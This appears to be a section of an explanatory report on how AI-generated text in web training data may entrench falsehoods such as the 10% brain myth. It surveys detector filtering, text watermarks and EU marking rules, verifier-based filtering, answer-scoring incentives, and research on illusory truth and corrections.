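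### Choosing and filtering the training corpus

A developer can reduce the amount of AI text in a corpus by taking more pages from prominent sites, where it is less than half as common as on obscure ones. This also reduces variety, since small sites cover subjects that large ones neglect. Filtering pages for quality does not ensure that they are accurate. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a system for cleaning web text, warns that the system favours educational content without checking facts, so it may keep misinformation. For example, it would probably keep a tidy lesson plan based on the myth of "visual learners".

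Another option is to keep text from before November 2022, which contains hardly any AI writing. Adding new text to this archive, rather than replacing the archive, prevents much of the damage seen in experiments on model collapse. But the older text contains falsehoods too, such as the 10% claim, which was in print by 1936. An archive that stops in 2022 also lacks any refutations published since.

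Developers who want recent human text have to separate it from AI text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained two small models over several generations on a mixture of Wikipedia text and the models' own output. A detector estimated the probability *q* that each passage was machine-written. The training program then drew passages at random, giving each a weight proportional to:

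(1 − *q*)ᵇ

The exponent *b* is at least 1, and higher values favour human-looking text more strongly. A passage with a 10% probability of being machine-written is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a 90% probability when *b* = 1, and 81 times as likely when *b* = 2.

Models trained on the whole mixture got steadily worse. Those trained with the detector did not, and their final perplexity was 1.5–26% lower, depending on the model and the mixture. When human and machine-written text were equally common, training with the detector gave better results than training on human text alone. Some of that advantage may come from extra training, because the program drew 50% more passages than the mixture contained.

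The detector was about 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86% accurate on new subjects and a new model. Such errors could affect some groups of writers much more than others, since Open Pangram made more errors on pages that mixed English with another language. Drayson and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and how varied and readable their writing was, but these measurements don't show whether the models repeated fewer falsehoods.

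A developer could instead remove pages that repeat one particular falsehood. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on what models learn about the same facts in English and Persian. Removing the Persian text that supplied a fact lowered accuracy on it, but removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. Targeted removal can work for a falsehood someone has already noticed, provided that pages refuting it stay in the training data.

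### Watermarks and the EU's marking duty

Detectors use a text's style to guess who wrote it. A watermark is more direct, because the company running the model puts a hidden pattern into the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Normally a random number determines which word is used. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether a passage follows it.

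A watermark can only be added where several words would fit equally well. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so that word can't carry the watermark. A short claim such as "humans use only 10% of their brains" also offers few word choices. Most of the watermark would be in the surrounding prose, and someone who copied only the claim would leave that part behind.

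Editing also weakens the watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, at a setting meant to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. After a quarter of the words were changed, it found the watermark in only 17%.

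These rates allow a rough estimate of what a filter could do. Suppose that 24% of a corpus is AI-written, all of it carries a watermark, and the developer removes everything the detector flags:

| Text in the corpus | Detection rate | AI share left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, 400 tokens | 95% | 1.6% |
| Unedited, 200 tokens | 80% | 6.0% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 20.9% |

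Companies have only just begun to watermark AI text, mainly because of European law, so the assumption that all of it carries a watermark is still far from true. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which has now passed (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

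By the end of July, about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with watermarking rules. Critics feared that watermarks would make AI prose worse. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, responded that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold of 200 tokens with the main providers. Many social media posts that repeat a myth are shorter than that.

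The Act also covers some people who publish AI text. If the text informs the public about a matter of public interest, they must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This gives publishers a reason to have someone read AI text before it goes online, which could reduce the number of falsehoods that pass from models' answers to web pages, though reviewers are unlikely to remove a myth they believe.

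The marking duty doesn't yet give developers a practical way to filter their training data. Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide, but OpenAI applies its own by default only in the EU. OpenAI also limits use of its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Each company's key can detect only that company's text. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations".

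Provenance records state where a file came from. Anthropic, for example, attaches a signed record to supported image files using an industry standard called C2PA. Such a record is part of the file's metadata, however, so it isn't carried over when someone copies a paragraph onto a web page.

### Filtering for authorship or for truth

Even a perfect watermark would not show whether a text is true. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and that translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person could acquire an AI mark when someone uses Claude to clean it up or translate it. A developer who removed all marked text would discard accurate translations along with invented facts.

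Removing AI text from the corpus can make a falsehood more or less common, depending on the subject. In the earlier example, 30% of human-written pages about the 10% myth support it, but only 5% of AI-written ones do. If AI wrote 24% of the pages, the share of all pages that support the myth is also 24%, and a perfect filter for AI text would raise it to 30%. In a data void where AI-written pages had copied one mistake, the same filter would make that mistake less common.

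The alternative is to filter text for accuracy, which requires a verifier such as a human expert or a stronger model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of repeatedly retraining a model on its own output after a verifier has removed the parts that look wrong. In one experiment, an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits produced poor pictures at first. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its pictures were much sharper, while those of a model retrained without a filter had badly deteriorated.

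The long-run result from Yi and colleagues is less reassuring, because the verifier's expectations may be slightly wrong. In their mathematical model, the verifier accepts data close enough to what it expects. They proved that repeated retraining eventually brings the language model to the centre of those expectations. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the language model ends up.

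Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimates centre on 12. Training pulls models towards 12, so the error of a model that starts at 15 falls from 5 to 2, but the error of one that starts at 11 rises from 1 to 2. Similarly, a verifier that rated the learning-styles myth as true could gradually filter out corrections of the myth and keep lesson plans based on it. The proof covers only models trained solely on filtered synthetic data, so adding fresh evidence could prevent this. Using several verifiers with different training data might also help, although they could all share a popular falsehood.

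### Changing how models answer

Post-training can teach a model to reject a myth even when the corpus supports it, as the vaccination results suggest. This works best for myths that developers already know about. Better incentives can discourage some other errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". If a test instead gave one point for a right answer, took away three for a wrong one and gave zero for declining, a model with a probability *p* of being right would gain by answering only if:

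*p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) > 0

Requiring a model to be more than 75% confident before it answers should discourage it from making up birthdays, but would do less to stop it from repeating popular falsehoods. For example, a model that is 90% confident that teaching should match learning styles would still say so.

For practical questions, the remedy with the largest measured effect is an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions, which cut the three chatbots' error rates on brain myths from 51–66% to 14–24%. However, Wang and colleagues found that methods of catching false premises also tend to "correct" true ones. If a share *f* of questions contains a false premise, a method must gain (1 − *f*) ÷ *f* points on those questions for every point it loses on the rest to break even. Wang and colleagues estimate that share at 13%, so the required gain is 6.7 points. If 40% of questions about learning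 styles assumed the myth, a gain of 1.5 points would be enough. Developers could therefore apply the check only to subjects where false premises are common. A general instruction to be accurate is weaker, since a chatbot can mislead people with carefully chosen facts.

A more radical approach is to stop models from memorising so many facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training corpus. The model would then learn how to use language without learning who did what, and would take its facts from documents supplied with the question. This might stop the model from memorising a false claim about a named politician. It would not stop the model from learning the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because that claim contains no names to replace. It would also make the model depend more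 on retrieval, so a data void on the web could do more damage.

Retrieval has its own weakness because copies look like independent confirmation. Suppose a page making a certain claim is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading one such page should raise an undecided reader's confidence from 50% to 67%. Ten copies mistaken for independent sources would raise it to 99.9%.

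Huang and colleagues showed that models can learn not to count repeated reports as independent evidence, but their prompts identified the repeats, which web pages rarely do. A search system could group pages with nearly identical wording, compare their dates and follow their citations, but a reworded copy with no citation would still look independent. Following the citation in *Cureus* would have led to a bixonimania preprint full of jokes, whereas thousands of pages repeating the 10% myth may derive from a few early misquotations without any citations leading back to them.

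### Helping readers judge what they read

Readers are less easily misled by repetition if they consider whether a claim is true when they first see it. *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) tested this in four experiments. Repetition did not make false statements, such as "the fastest land animal is the leopard", more believable to participants who had rated how true each statement was when they first saw it.

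Rating a claim's accuracy protected people from the illusory-truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem truer, only if they already had the relevant knowledge. According to the British Psychological Society, rating an obscure claim, such as that Garfield was the twenty-first American president, gave no later protection. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (2025) suggests this may be because people who judge a statement store a "true" or "false" tag with it in memory. If so, someone who believes the myth that we use only 10% of our brains would probably tag it as true, and rating it wouldn't help.

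Rating accuracy can also reduce the effect of repetition on belief in news headlines. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had 575 people rate headlines for either interest or truthfulness. Seeing a headline earlier made it seem more accurate only to those who had rated its interest. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024) extended this research to people who review online posts for a living, who were also susceptible to repetition. In general samples from India and the Philippines, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false COVID-19 headlines by 4.4% and 7.0%, respectively, when people had only rated how interesting the headlines were.

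These results fit the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, in which repetition had much less effect on people who had judged whether statements were true when they first encountered them. But the protection may last only about two days, so a single prompt is unlikely to help for long. Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to help. In experiments described by Nieman Lab (2021), a $1 bonus for accuracy made no difference, even when the researchers kept reminding participants about it.

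Chatbots could ask users to consider whether a claim is true, but this would be least natural in practical requests, where it is most needed. A teacher who wants worksheets, for example, would probably find the question irritating.

General warnings are easier to add, and many chatbots already carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Psychologists have had some success in reducing the illusory truth effect by warning people that some of the statements they are about to read may be false. But when Ye and colleagues looked for what explained the differences between experiments, they singled out the type of statement, the initial task, the time people had to read and explicit signs that a statement was true or false, but not general warnings. A notice under every answer also doesn't help readers decide which sentence to doubt.

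Labeling a specific claim as false can be much more useful than labeling text as AI-written. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which marking headlines as "disputed" had little impact, while marking them as "false" eliminated the effect of repetition. Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in true and false ones alike, so these labels could reduce belief in a chatbot's corrections as well as its mistakes. They may also reduce the audience for both. Uuk quotes Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage less with media once they know AI generated it.

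The timing of a label matters too. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Bownds, 2021) reproduces the abstract of a study by Brashier and colleagues in which 2,683 people saw "true" or "false" tags before, during or after reading headlines. A week later, those who had seen the tags afterwards were best at telling true headlines from false ones. This timing suits chatbots, because people who ask about a myth have usually come across it already.

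A correction should also say what is true instead. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) explain that people may accept a claim that feels true without much analysis if no other explanation comes easily to mind. This fits the warehouse experiment, where giving an alternative cause made the correction more effective. A chatbot correcting the 10% myth could say that the whole brain is active and explain how the figure came to be credited to William James. This takes more space than "that's a myth", and it requires a true explanation, which may not exist yet for a new rumour. A detailed refutation can have a much longer-lasting effect than an accuracy prompt, as the two-month follow-up of conspiracy believers showed.

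### Can a clean corpus restore independence?

The remedies for the training corpus rest on the assumption that models have not influenced human writing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that this may no longer be true. They are concerned about people who adopt a chatbot's advice or framing of a problem with little checking and then act on it. Keeping old text, removing AI text and paying people for new writing can all keep a corpus clean, but none of these makes its writers independent of AI.

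A teacher who picked up the learning-styles myth from a chatbot could repeat it in a lesson plan written without AI help. The plan would have no watermark, and a perfect detector would correctly classify it as human-written. A developer might also buy it as new human-written training data.

The objection is right in principle, and the spread of "delve" in podcasts shows that models can influence how people speak. How much it matters depends on how far people's own writing follows the models. In the earlier example, AI wrote 24% of the corpus and models reproduced the corpus exactly. If people's own writing moves 1 point towards a myth for every 10 points that models move, an original 10-point rise in the models eventually grows to 14.6 points without a filter and 11.1 with a perfect one. If people's writing moves 5 points for every 10, the rise grows to 26.3 points without a filter and still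 doubles to 20 with a perfect one.

Nobody has measured this influence for factual claims. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that existing studies don't show widespread delegation, since most measure intentions or self-reported use. They also write that homogenisation is not inevitable, because it depends on how many companies provide models, how similar the models' answers are, how closely people follow the advice and whether they have other sources of expertise.

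The best reply is that people influenced by AI can still gather the independent evidence needed to correct a falsehood. A brain scan, for example, will show activity throughout the brain whatever the radiologist has read about the 10% myth. In the lock-in model, new thermometer readings eventually correct the group's estimate even though people and the language model influence each other, provided they don't trust each other too much. Developers can therefore make up for some of the lost independence by adding new measurements and experiments to the corpus. This reply is much weaker for moral and political views, because no instrument can settle them and it may be impossible to find out what someone would have valued if they had never used a chatbot.

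### Following a fixed set of falsehoods

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that governments may have to act on problems like feedback loops before they fully understand them. It compares this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread. But acting early on a false alarm also does harm, for example when a filter discards accurate pages. Regular measurement would make it easier to judge when action is worthwhile.

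The most useful measurement would track the same falsehoods across successive models, new web pages and opinion surveys. Several existing projects cover parts of this. NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots, but on claims that are spreading at the time. TruthfulQA has a fixed set of questions, but they are public, so models may have memorised the answers. Pew and Visokay et al. measured AI text in successive Common Crawl snapshots but did not track particular claims. Surveys of brain myths have sampled different groups of people at different times.

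A combined programme could start with about 50 falsehoods, including famous myths, obscure claims and beliefs that scientists have only recently overturned. It should also include true statements, to catch models that reject everything. Researchers would test each new model on every claim, first with a direct question and then with a practical request that assumes the claim is true. They would keep some of the wording secret so that developers can't train on it. Where possible, they should also test the model before post-training, because post-training can hide a falsehood that the model has learned more firmly from its corpus.

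Researchers would sample newly published web pages on each subject and record whether each page asserts the claim, rejects it or merely assumes it, as a worksheet for "visual learners" does. The surveys would need the same wording each time but new respondents, because asking people about a myth repeats it to them. They would also need to be large. If 65% of people believe a myth, a change of less than about 3 percentage points between two random samples of 2,000 could easily be due to chance.

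The order of events would be the best clue to whether models were spreading a myth. It would be worrying if the myth became more common in the answers of two successive models, then on new web pages and then in surveys, while similar myths that the models had not changed their answers on stayed level. If belief rose in surveys first, a film or a news story would be a more likely cause.
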